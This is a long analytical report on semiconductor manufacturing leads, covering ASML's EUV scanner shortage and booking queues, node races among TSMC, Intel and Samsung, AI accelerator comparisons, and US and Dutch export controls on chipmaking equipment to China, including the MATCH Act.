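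When every wafer is already sold, the main drawback of upgrading a scanner is the time it is out of service. If an upgrade stops a scanner for two weeks and then makes it 10% faster, the chipmaker gains an extra tenth of a week's output each week and needs 20 weeks to make up what it lost. If a software upgrade gives the same speedup but takes only one day, the chipmaker makes up the loss in ten days.

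Chipmakers are eagerly buying upgrades from ASML. Its income from service and upgrades was €3.29 billion in the third quarter, above the €2.9 billion it had forecast, and it expected growth of more than 30% for the year. Part of that income comes from ordinary maintenance, but customers have also asked ASML to develop new upgrades faster, and it plans to release more in 2027 and 2028.

Faster scanners raise a fab's output only if the rest of the fab can keep up, as Nordqvist notes. A fab that is short of etching machines gains nothing from printing more wafers. Upgrades also increase the output of companies that are already ahead but don't help newcomers, which have no scanners to upgrade.

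### What an early booking is worth

Waiting for scanners can keep a chipmaker behind a rival even if its technology is just as good. Suppose two chipmakers with equally good processes each want 20 EUV scanners. One booked early and receives them in mid-2027, while the other orders in October 2026 and receives them in mid-2028. In that year, the first company's scanners can print 0.6 to 1.7 million wafers. The company can use the income to pay for its next fab, and its engineers gain a year of experience.

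TSMC seems to be in this comfortable position. In July it said that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, and in October it kept its 2026 investment plan at $60 billion to $64 billion. ASML could still have a shortage if other customers bear it. For example, if customers wanted 100 machines and ASML made 85, TSMC could get all 35 it asked for while the others got 50 of the 65 they wanted. The others would be 23% short, compared with 15% overall. TSMC also has a reason to sound confident, since its own customers might otherwise turn to Samsung or Intel. Its July statement came before ASML's admission.

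TSMC's customers also have to wait. According to Patel, Google sold a large number of its TPUs to Anthropic in 2025, then realised that it needed more for itself and asked TSMC for extra capacity. TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% more for 2026. Patel says he inferred this from data on orders and data centres, so the details may be wrong, but his account suggests that even one of the world's richest companies could not get all the capacity it wanted.

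Higher prices would normally shorten such a queue. KSL puts an EUV machine at $200 million and Patel at $300 million to $400 million, so 3.5 of them cost between $0.7 billion and $1.4 billion. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion, and the scanners last for many years. Some chipmakers would surely pay much more to get their machines a year earlier. ASML plans to raise prices in 2027 and 2028, but Patel says it has never raised them by more than the machines improved. As long as prices stay below what buyers would pay, the order in which customers book matters more.

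Customers have shown interest in ordering machines for 2029 and even 2030, but ASML is not yet accepting those orders. Dassen said that ASML did not want to fill those years with orders from three customers and then have to turn away a fourth. ASML also wants to see whether the customers will be ready and whether it can deliver. This policy makes it harder for the largest chipmakers to reserve several years of production and shut out everyone else.

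ASML's expansion may help TeraFab, a chip factory that Elon Musk is building in Texas to supply SpaceX and Tesla. TeraFab has yet to produce a chip, but Dassen told reporters in July that ASML's expansion plans took TeraFab's needs into account (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*). A newcomer with enough money can evidently get a place in the queue. But scanners alone won't give TeraFab a working process or a good yield, and an experienced chipmaker could have used every machine it receives sooner.

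### If spending on AI falls

ASML has to hire staff, order parts and build factories years before it knows whether customers will still want the machines. The Eindhoven expansion carries the most risk, because it opens in 2029 and ASML has no orders for that year.

Investors have become more cautious. Between June and October, ASML's share price fell from more than 45 times its expected earnings to about 30 times, even though analysts were raising their earnings forecasts. Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Reuters that the multiple could fall to the low 20s in a downturn. He attributed the fall mainly to doubts about very high expectations for 2028 and 2029, and said that worries about financing AI investment and about electricity for data centres could also weigh on ASML. However, an August 2026 case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* suggests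 that financing is unlikely to be the bottleneck for AI computing power. Anthropic is a favourable case because it is growing fast, and an electricity shortage could slow spending even if money remained plentiful.

A mild slowdown would mostly shorten the queue. If customers want 20% more machines than ASML can make and then cut their plans by 15%, demand falls to 102% of capacity and ASML still sells everything it can make. A 40% cut would leave 28% of its capacity unused. Down payments discourage cancellations, but a chipmaker facing empty fabs might prefer to lose the deposit than pay for the whole machine.

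A company trying to catch up would do best to order during a slump, when cancelled orders would free production slots and ASML would have reason to offer better terms. Long waits would no longer protect the early buyers from competitors, but they would still have their scanners, which can work for a decade or more. They could also cut prices, since they would already have paid for most of their equipment. The company catching up would therefore need owners or a government willing to spend heavily on new capacity when the market already had too much.

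## How chipmakers and chip designers win and lose a lead

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their EUV scanners from ASML, so none of them can stay ahead for long just by owning a better machine. TSMC's long lead has been a series of head starts, each of which it had to earn separately. Nvidia, AMD and Google are in a similar position one stage later in the supply chain, because TSMC makes accelerators for all three.

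### Who reached each node first

The table gives the start of volume production at the last four nodes. Intel names its nodes differently, so the Intel column lists the process that engineers usually compare with the other two. The dates for 2 nm come from Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*.

| Node | TSMC | Samsung | Intel | TSMC's lead over Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
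| 7 nm | April 2018 | October 2018 | Mid-2019 (10 nm) | 14 months |
| 5 nm | April 2020 | 2020 | September 2023 (Intel 4) | 41 months |
| 3 nm | December 2022 | June 2022 | Mid-2024 (Intel 3) | 18 months |
| 2 nm | December 2025 | Mid-2025 | November 2025 (18A) | −1 month |

Going by these dates, TSMC was the last to reach 2 nm. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) also places it last by product release, with Intel's and Samsung's first 2 nm products on sale in the first quarter of 2026 and TSMC's expected in the third.

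But the three companies' production starts were not equivalent. TSMC began at two large fabs at once. Intel began on its development lines in Oregon and admits that its yields will not be world-class until 2027. Tom's Hardware points out that Samsung's process may be a renamed version of its 3 nm one. Samsung's six-month lead at 3 nm meant even less. It had introduced a new transistor, called gate-all-around because the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. But according to SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries*, the only chip in this "volume production" was a tiny one for mining bitcoin. TSMC kept the older transistor at 3 nm and won the customers.

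A lead at one node rarely lasts less than a year, because rivals can't react quickly. Developing a node such as A14, building the fabs and ramping up production takes five to seven years, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Because a new node comes out every two to three years, a foundry has two or three in development at once. A rival that notices a clever technique in TSMC's current node may be too late to use it in its own next node.

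A chipmaker's lead rarely lasts more than two nodes because so much of the knowledge spreads. ASML can build what one chipmaker learns about a scanner into the next machine it sells to the others. The makers of resists and etching tools also serve all three companies, and engineers change jobs. Customers also help rivals catch up because they want a second supplier. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026) lists eight large chip designers that are said to be evaluating Intel's next node, 14A.

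### How Intel lost its lead

In the early 2010s Intel was about three and a half years ahead of TSMC. It put FinFETs, transistors whose channel stands up like a fin, into production in 2011, and TSMC followed in 2015. Intel's next node, 14 nm, was somewhat late, arriving in 2014. The following node, 10 nm, was about three years late. Intel had planned it for about 2016, moved it to 2017, shipped a single laptop chip in small numbers in 2018 and reached volume production only in 2019.

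Intel had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, when the usual target for a new node was about twice as many. It had only immersion scanners, so some layers took five or six passes. It also changed the metal in the finest wires and moved the electrical contacts on top of the transistors. In 2018 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, admitted that the target had been too ambitious.

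Intel's late adoption of EUV, the usual explanation for its lost lead, fits the 5 nm generation better than the 10 nm failure. Techzine's *ASML expects first High NA EUV based chips within a few months* (2026) describes Intel as having stayed with DUV while TSMC used EUV to build a lead. More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (2026) also attributes years of delay to Intel's caution. But TSMC's first 7 nm process used only DUV, as Intel's 10 nm process did, and it went into production on time in 2018. TSMC added EUV for a few layers a year later, once the light sources were strong enough. Intel's first EUV process, Intel 4, followed in 2023, after further delays.

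Intel's large investment in ASML in 2012 helped produce a machine that TSMC and Samsung could also buy, and both used it in products years before Intel did.

TSMC has generally changed fewer things at a time than Intel. It proved its 7 nm process without EUV before adding EUV. At 2 nm it introduced gate-all-around transistors but left the power wiring on the front of the chip, and it will move the wiring to the back in A16. Intel made both changes together in 18A. That makes Intel's design nominally more advanced, but its engineers have more possible causes to check when yields are poor.

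### Intel and TSMC disagree about High-NA

Intel is determined not to be late again, and by July 2026 it was using High-NA EUV for some Panther Lake layers, although the 18A process doesn't need it. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel has also qualified those layers on low-NA machines, with matching yields. It can therefore switch back if something goes wrong.

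Three months earlier, TSMC's Kevin Zhang had called High-NA machines "very, very expensive" and said the company had no current plans to adopt them, as The Edge Singapore reported. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CFO confirms that 14A will be more expensive to use* gives prices of about $380 million for a High-NA scanner and $235 million for a low-NA one.

The choice between low-NA and High-NA EUV lithography depends on how many low-NA exposures one High-NA exposure replaces. *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* (Patel and Koch, 2025) reports an IBM estimate that a High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a low-NA one. At that ratio, two low-NA exposures cost 20% less than one High-NA exposure, while one High-NA exposure costs 17% less than three low-NA exposures.

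This counts only exposures, but multi-patterning also needs extra etching and deposition. IBM put the full cost of a four-mask low-NA process at 1.7 to 2.1 times that of a single High-NA pass, compared with 4 / 2.5 = 1.6 for the exposures alone. If each mask accounts for an equal share of IBM's figure, two masks would cost 0.85 to 1.05 times as much as the High-NA pass, or about the same. But the simplest form of double patterning needs fewer extra steps than IBM's four-mask process, so low-NA probably keeps a small advantage there.

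The speed of the machine matters too. Dividing each scanner's price by its output gives a rough comparison of equipment cost per exposure. For a High-NA scanner at 175 wafers an hour and a low-NA one at 220, the ratio is

(380 / 175) / (235 / 220) = 2.0.

High-NA probably processes 135 wafers an hour when it has to stitch two half-fields together, and at that rate the ratio rises to 2.6. High-NA is therefore cheapest for small dies, such as those in Panther Lake and memory chips, and most expensive for the huge dies in AI accelerators.

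This supports Hutcheson's view in *The Chip Insider®* (2026) that price was a convenient excuse. Two low-NA scanners cost about as much as one High-NA scanner, and memory makers, who watch costs more closely than anyone, are adopting High-NA. Hutcheson thinks TSMC's real problem is that its AI customers refuse the half-size field. He expected TSMC to wait for larger masks, which he predicted would arrive in 2029.

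Events have only partly confirmed his view. In September, ASML (2026) announced that TSMC would use High-NA in volume production from 2030, and that the two companies were leading an effort to introduce 12-inch masks. Those masks should not be ready for production until 2033, so TSMC intends to start without them. The 2030 date fits well with a SemiAnalysis model, cited by More Than Moore, in which High-NA becomes cheaper for most layers at around that time. TSMC may have been sincere in what it said about the price.

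Samsung's foundry is adopting High-NA EUV more slowly than Intel because it first has to restore its profits, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus*. Samsung's memory business and SK Hynix both plan to use High-NA in 2028, according to 박 and 황 (2026), in *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'*.

The cost comparison matters less for Intel because it already owned the scanners for research. Printing Panther Lake layers on them costs only the running expenses, frees time on its low-NA machines, and gives Intel experience. An Intel engineer recalled in *Turning another EUVL resolution knob* (Hogan, 2025) that low-NA EUV took more than seven years to get from the first available tools to manufacturing. Intel shortened the wait to about two years this time by having ASML assemble the first complete machine at Intel's site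 and by preparing masks and resists before the machine was ready.

According to *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* (Amir, 2026), Intel had processed more than a million wafers with High-NA by September 2026, about three-quarters of the world total. The count includes tests and research, so it gives little indication of how many went into products.

Intel has had High-NA machines since 2024, but this head start has not yet produced a lead in chips. Patel and Koch expect High-NA to save money on only about three of roughly 100 layers at 14A. Intel itself expects 14A to come "within 5%" of the performance of TSMC's A14, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14*. TSMC promises that A14 will be 10% to 15% faster than its 2 nm process, which went into production three years earlier. At that pace, a 5% deficit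 is worth

3 × ln 1.05 / ln 1.15 = 1.0 year to 3 × ln 1.05 / ln 1.10 = 1.5 years.

Intel's advantage could grow in the 2030s, when more layers will need High-NA. But TSMC will then buy a more mature machine, which Intel helped ASML debug.

### Nvidia, AMD and Google compared

Accelerators change faster than nodes, and their makers publish specifications that are easy to compare. The table lists peak 16-bit performance in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) and memory bandwidth in terabytes per second. Google does not usually disclose which nodes its chips use.

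| Chip | Available | Node | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Performance (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Late 2022 | 5 nm family | 3.35 | 989 |
| Nvidia H200 | Mid-2024 | 5 nm family | 4.8 | 989 |
| Nvidia B200 | End of 2024 | 5 nm family | 8.0 | 2,250 |
| AMD MI300X | December 2023 | 5 and 6 nm | 5.3 | 1,307 |
| AMD MI325X | End of 2024 | 5 and 6 nm | 6.0 | 1,307 |
| AMD MI355X | Mid-2025 | 3 and 6 nm | 8.0 | 2,517 |
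| Google TPU v5p | December 2023 | – | 2.77 | 459 |
| Google TPU v6e | December 2024 | – | 1.64 | 918 |
| Google TPU v7 | November 2025 | – | 7.4 | 2,307 |

Between the H100 and the B200, about two and a quarter years apart, the performance of Nvidia's chips grew by 44% a year and their bandwidth by 47%. The formula *T* = ln *R* / ln *g* converts the ratio *R* between two chips into a gap in years, where *g* is the annual growth factor (1.44 for performance and 1.47 for bandwidth). For example, at the end of 2024 the B200 was 1.72 times as fast as AMD's MI325X, and ln 1.72 / ln 1.44 is 1.5 years, or 18 months.

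| End of | Rival and Nvidia chip | Gap in performance | Gap in bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | MI300X and H100 | AMD 9 months ahead | AMD 14 months ahead |
| 2023 | TPU v5p and H100 | Google 25 months behind | Google 6 months behind |
| 2024 | MI325X and B200 | AMD 18 months behind | AMD 9 months behind |
| 2024 | TPU v6e and B200 | Google 29 months behind | Google 49 months behind |
| 2025 | MI355X and B200 | AMD 4 months ahead | Level |
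| 2025 | TPU v7 and B200 | Google 1 month ahead | Google 2 months behind |

Nvidia also had the B300 on sale by the end of 2025, but that chip mainly improved memory capacity and 4-bit arithmetic. Both rivals had therefore drawn level on these measures. The lead lasted no more than a year or two and depended on who had released a chip most recently.

AMD's case also shows that a newer node does not guarantee a better chip. AMD moved to 3 nm a generation before Nvidia but only caught up with it. Google's v6e does very poorly in this table because it is a small, cheap chip. It does far better on performance per dollar.

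AMD's MI300X was faster on paper than Nvidia's H100 for most of 2024, but AMD sold only about $5 billion worth of AI accelerators that year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which includes networking, was $115 billion in its almost identical financial year. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest.

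### What keeps a leader in front

Rivals find it hard to catch Nvidia by matching its current chip, because Nvidia releases a new one every year. Suppose a rival needs three years to design a chip that matches today's best. If Nvidia improves by 44% a year, its chip will be three times as fast by then (1.44³ = 2.99). The rival therefore has to design for the performance it expects Nvidia to reach, and every six months of delay lowers its relative performance by a sixth. For example, a chip at the B200's level is 31 months behind Rubin, which has a planned bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second.

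A good design is also worth little without **reserved capacity**. An accelerator needs processor dies, a place on a packaging line and several stacks of HBM, and the scarcest of these sets the output. If each accelerator contains two processor dies and eight memory stacks, then

accelerators = the smallest of (dies / 2), (packaging slots) and (HBM stacks / 8).

If each accelerator needs two dies, eight memory stacks and one packaging slot, a rival with two million good dies, four million stacks and 600,000 packaging slots can make only 500,000 accelerators before it runs out of stacks. That is half of what its dies would allow.

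TSMC plans its capacity years ahead with its customers, which favours those that can promise large orders. Nvidia had about $50 billion of commitments to its suppliers in late 2025, and Morgan Stanley estimated that Nvidia had booked some 60% of TSMC's advanced packaging for 2026. Memory makers now sign long-term agreements with their buyers too, ASML's chief executive said on a call in July (transcribed by Statementdog). Such bookings can keep a rival's better chip off the market for a year or more, but if demand falls, the leader has to pay for capacity it no longer needs.

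**Software** also ties buyers to Nvidia. Since 2007 Nvidia has offered CUDA, a programming platform that runs only on its own chips. Most AI researchers work in a higher-level framework such as PyTorch, but it relies on thousands of small routines that engineers have tuned for CUDA. AMD has an alternative called ROCm, and Google has its own compiler. A buyer that switches has to retune its routines, find new bugs and retrain its staff.

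The cost of switching is largely fixed, so it matters less to a bigger buyer. If switching costs $50 million and the rival's chips are 20% cheaper for the same work, a company has to spend more than $250 million on chips before it gains anything. A university or start-up will stay with Nvidia. For a company that spends tens of billions, the cost is trivial, which helps to explain why the largest buyers have done the most to move away from CUDA.

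Foundries have a similar hold on their customers, because a chip designed for TSMC's process won't work at Intel or Samsung without an expensive redesign. Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* that TSMC released the nearly final design kit for A14 in November 2026. Customers that start work with it now are unlikely to change foundry before production begins in 2028. TSMC has also made the design rules for A13, due in 2029, compatible with A14, so these customers can move to it with less work.

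**Learning from volume** matters more for AI chips than for most others. A common approximation for yield is

yield = *e*^(−*A* × *D*),

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of one square centimetre has a yield of 90%, and a die the size of the H100's has one of 44%. Halving the defects raises the phone chip's yield to 95%, a gain that hardly matters. It raises the large die's yield to 67%, which gives half as many good chips again from each wafer. (Designers reduce the problem by building in spare circuits.) A foundry finds the causes of defects by running wafers, so the one with the most orders tends to improve fastest, and AI companies have good reason to stay with it.

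The leader can then spend its profits on staying ahead. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC made about $24 billion in operating profit and invested $15.7 billion in fabs and equipment. Its gross margin was 67.7%, up from 59.5% three quarters earlier (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025). Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in its financial year 2025, twice as much as AMD spent in 2024. Nvidia's spending was 10% of its revenue, while AMD's was 25% of its revenue and also had to cover the development of central processors.

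Profits alone don't secure a lead. Intel was highly profitable when it had trouble with its 10 nm process, and more money could not make the process work sooner.

### What ends a lead

Missing a node hurts a company most when it both designs and makes its chips. Intel's fabs were stuck on 14 nm for years, which kept its processors there too. AMD, which had sold its fabs a decade earlier, moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2019 and took a large share of Intel's market. A fabless leader is at less risk because its rivals usually depend on the same foundry and suffer the same delay.

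Design flaws can still delay a chip. A flaw in Blackwell delayed Nvidia by some months in 2024, but AMD's newest chip was about 18 months behind in performance when the B200 arrived, so Nvidia kept its lead despite the delay. By the end of 2025, Nvidia no longer had a lead that large.

Large **customers that design their own chips** are probably a greater threat to Nvidia than AMD is. High profit margins give them the incentive. Suppose an accelerator sells for $30,000, and a cloud company could have an equally good one made for $12,000 after spending $1 billion on the design. It would recover the design cost after

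1,000,000,000 / (30,000 − 12,000) = 56,000 chips,

about as many as a single large data centre holds. These are round numbers, but they show why Google, Amazon and a few others design accelerators and smaller companies don't. The home-made chip doesn't even have to be as good. Leaving aside design and electricity costs, it would pay for itself with 40% of the performance of Nvidia's.

Large cloud companies, the customers best able to leave Nvidia, have accounted for around half of its data-centre sales in recent years. Google now also sells its TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic. Nvidia could cut prices in response, but this would reduce the profits that pay for its research and advance bookings.

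The third danger is a **change in workload**, which can make a leader's strengths less valuable even if its products keep improving. Training a model requires enormous amounts of arithmetic. When a model answers a user, it produces text one piece (or token) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. For a single user, the maximum speed is therefore

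tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

If it has to read 50 gigabytes from memory for each token, an H100 can produce at most 67 tokens a second, an MI300X 106 and a B200 160. The number of operations per second hardly matters unless the chip serves many users at once, when it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. As more spending goes from training to serving users, a designer with a cheaper way to provide bandwidth could gain on Nvidia. Nvidia seems aware of this, since in December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that specialised in fast answers.

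TSMC said in July that AI agents, which carry out tasks by running other software, were reviving the need for central processors in AI data centres. This helps AMD and Intel more than Nvidia, but TSMC expects to benefit either way because almost all designers of central processors are its customers. Phones had an even larger effect on demand in the 2010s. Intel dominated personal computers but never gained a foothold in phones, while TSMC made phone chips in vast numbers and used the income and experience to develop its next nodes. By the time Intel's 10 nm process failed, TSMC, its main rival, already had enough customers to fund a technology lead.

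## How export licences act on the lead

A government can lengthen a chip lead by restricting who may buy chipmaking machines. Since 2019 the Netherlands and the United States have extended their restrictions from EUV to older and older DUV scanners, but after each step Chinese fabs could still buy some equipment. In December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a law aimed at the remaining trade, including the servicing of scanners that China already has.

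### Who can refuse a licence

ASML needs a Dutch export licence for any machine on a list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. National governments apply the common list in the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, and EUV scanners are on that list. Most of its entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that adopt new entries by consensus. Agreement on new entries has been very difficult since 2022 because Russia is a member. The regulation also lets a member state control other goods for reasons of public security, and the Dutch government used this power for immersion scanners.

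American export law can apply to a Dutch machine because of its parts, the technology behind it, or the people who work on it. For most goods going to China, the United States claims authority if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the value. In 2023 it cut this threshold to zero for some immersion scanners. A €75 million scanner with €5 million of controlled American parts is at about 7%, so the 25% rule would not cover it. Under the zero threshold, a single controlled American part is enough for the United States to claim authority over the scanner.

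The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts. A separate rule requires American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese fab, wherever they live and whoever employs them.

### From EUV to older scanners

In 2018 the Dutch government granted ASML a licence to send an EUV scanner to SMIC, China's largest foundry. The licence lapsed in June 2019, before ASML had shipped the machine. After American lobbying, the government did not renew it, and ASML has never delivered an EUV scanner to China.

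The table lists the main steps since then. The NXT models are ASML's immersion scanners, and higher numbers are newer.

| Date | Government | What it restricted | What Chinese fabs could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Netherlands | EUV | All DUV scanners |
| October 2022 | United States | American tools and American staff for advanced fabs | Dutch and Japanese tools and service |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | NXT:2000i and newer | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
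| November 2023 | United States | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i for advanced fabs | The same models for other fabs |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i for all Chinese fabs | Licensed sales for older chips, dry scanners, service |
| December 2024 | United States | 24 more types of tool, and sales to 140 more companies | Most Dutch and Japanese exports, which had an exemption |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | More measuring and inspection equipment | Service of machines already in China |

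The Dutch rule of 2023 covered immersion scanners with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less on a single machine. That included ASML's NXT:2000i, specified at 1.4 nanometres, but not the main version of the NXT:1980i, specified at 1.6. This difference of only 0.2 nanometres had little to do with which chips a fab could make. TSMC started 7 nm production when the NXT:2000i was barely available.

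Restrictions on particular fabs have a different weakness, which is that companies can get around them. The same scanner can print both old and new kinds of chip, so a company can order one for a fab that makes car chips and later use it for something else. It can also buy through a subsidiary that is not on any list. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) names front companies and subsidiaries as one of the two problems the MATCH Act should solve. In September 2025 the US government extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. It suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China, so the restrictions no longer covered these companies automatically when senators drafted the bill.

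The other problem is that American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service their machines in advanced Chinese fabs. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron still are, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The United States has made no substantive change to its equipment controls since December 2024, according to the same analysis.

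### Stockpiling before the deadlines

Chinese fabs usually had months of warning. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed on tighter controls in January 2023, the Dutch rule took effect in September, and ASML had licences to keep shipping the newly restricted models until the end of the year. (The Dutch government partly revoked one of these licences shortly before it expired.)

ASML's annual reports show the effect. The 2025 figure is the combined share for all three markets minus the shares for Taiwan and South Korea. The 2026 figure is one-fifth of the midpoint of ASML's sales forecast, based on the share given in IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

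| Year | ASML's total sales (€ billion) | China's share | Sales to China (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18.6 | 15% | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 21.2 | 14% | 2.9 |
| 2023 | 27.6 | 26% | 7.3 |
| 2024 | 28.3 | 36% | 10.2 |
| 2025 | 32.7 | 29% | 9.5 |
| 2026 (expected) | 44.5 | 20% | 8.9 |

IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives China's share of ASML's sales as 33% for 2025, but that figure probably excludes service.

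China's share of ASML's sales has almost halved since 2024, but its spending has fallen by only about an eighth. The share fell mostly because AI companies' suppliers in other countries are buying much more. Chinese fabs still spend three times as much with ASML as they did in 2022.

China bought about €27 billion worth of equipment and service from 2023 to 2025. If it had kept its 2022 share of 14%, it would have bought €12.4 billion. The extra €14.6 billion would pay for nearly 200 immersion scanners at €75 million each, though much of it was spent on dry scanners and service.

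It is hard to tell how much of this was stockpiling. ASML said at the time that it was filling older Chinese orders, which it could finally do because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. China was also building many fabs for ordinary chips. But buyers who feared further restrictions had good reason to order early, and IO+ reports, without giving a source, that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have enough DUV machines in reserve for three years of expansion. If that is right, a ban on new sales from mid-2027 would not limit their growth until 2030.

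### What the MATCH Act would require

U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in April 2026, and the House has its own version. The bill would ban sales of certain types of equipment and sales to certain buyers.

The ban by type covers all of China, as well as Russia, Iran and North Korea, and applies to tools that these countries cannot make for themselves. Under the Senate text, a Chinese tool counts as comparable only if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use it as the market leader's. China must also make enough of them to meet 75% of the demand from all the restricted countries. The ban includes every immersion DUV scanner and certain etching and deposition tools, whatever the result of that test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), in a draft from March, adds that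 the ban applies "regardless of overlay", which would end the distinctions between NXT models.

The ban by buyer covers almost all equipment, including dry scanners, going to an advanced Chinese-owned fab. It also applies to every fab that belongs to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei or a Chinese toolmaker, or to any of their affiliates and partners, so even an SMIC fab that makes only simple chips for cars would lose access. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's, would keep their access to equipment that the countrywide ban covers.

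Both bans cover in-person and remote servicing, defined to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and help with troubleshooting. This would affect part of the stockpile, because a scanner still in its crates needs ASML's engineers to install and calibrate it.

Allied countries would have 150 days to adopt controls with the same effect. The US government could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was taking concrete steps. After that, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on the ally's exports. It could claim authority over any item that contains American parts or a chip presumed to have been made with American technology, and practically every modern machine contains such a chip. If the president signed the Senate's version at the end of December 2026, the deadline would be the end of May 2027, or the end of August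 with the full extension.

The House draft expires after five years and the Senate text has no end date, an important difference even though ChinaTalk describes the two versions as identical in substance and different mainly in tone. China might need more than five years to build a good immersion scanner of its own, in which case the House ban could expire while it still matters.

### The bill's status in December 2026

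On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the MATCH Act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, said the House could vote that week. The Senate would then have to pass the same text and the president sign it. As of 9 December, none of this had happened. The bill looked likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, as *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes.

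The version in the defence bill is weaker than the original. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. The service restrictions also seem to have survived in some form, as Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) relays a *South China Morning Post* report that the text presses allies to stop maintaining tools in Chinese fabs. The details could matter a great deal, for example if the final text covers only the most advanced fabs.

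Some of the bill's momentum came from a scandal unrelated to lithography. Shepardson and Freifeld write that lawmakers looked harder at China's access to American AI chips after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. American officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress in early December that he had not shared sensitive information. The equipment controls advanced together with two other measures in the defence bill, on the export and tracking of AI chips.

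The scandal probably sped the bill up more than it changed the outcome. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers were already moving in July to put the three measures into the defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle. Politico reported on 3 December that he had backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Days later, Senator Ruben Gallego was still suggesting that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, but the text released on 8 December included it.

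### The Dutch and Chinese responses

In November the Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The government objects mainly to the United States making the decisions. It prefers to judge licences case by case and has itself restricted more and more scanners since 2023.

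Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch foreign trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the United States should not set export policy for Dutch companies. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that the government is working with Germany, France and the European Commission. If the U.S. bill becomes law, the Dutch government intends to ask Washington not to apply the restrictions. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, has said that allies should agree on export restrictions together.

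ChinaTalk describes a case in which European resistance worked. In 1982 the Reagan administration used sanctions to try to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the sanctions within months. But those governments considered the pipeline important to their energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the income of a few companies. The EU could forbid ASML to obey the American rules, as it has done with some American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. ASML would then have to choose between breaking European law and risking its supply of parts from San Diego, so the ban would probably hurt ASML before it hurt the United States.

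ASML also has less to lose during the current shortage than its Chinese sales suggest. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales is at risk, which is most of ASML's business in China. It also reports an estimate by Roger Dassen of ASML that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%. Those figures must include lost machine sales, because service and upgrades make up only about 28% of ASML's revenue. If China accounted for a fifth of that, losing it all would reduce total revenue by less than 6%. ASML could sell many of the immersion scanners it withheld from China to other customers, since it cannot meet demand in 2027 and 2028. The loss would hurt it much more in a slump.

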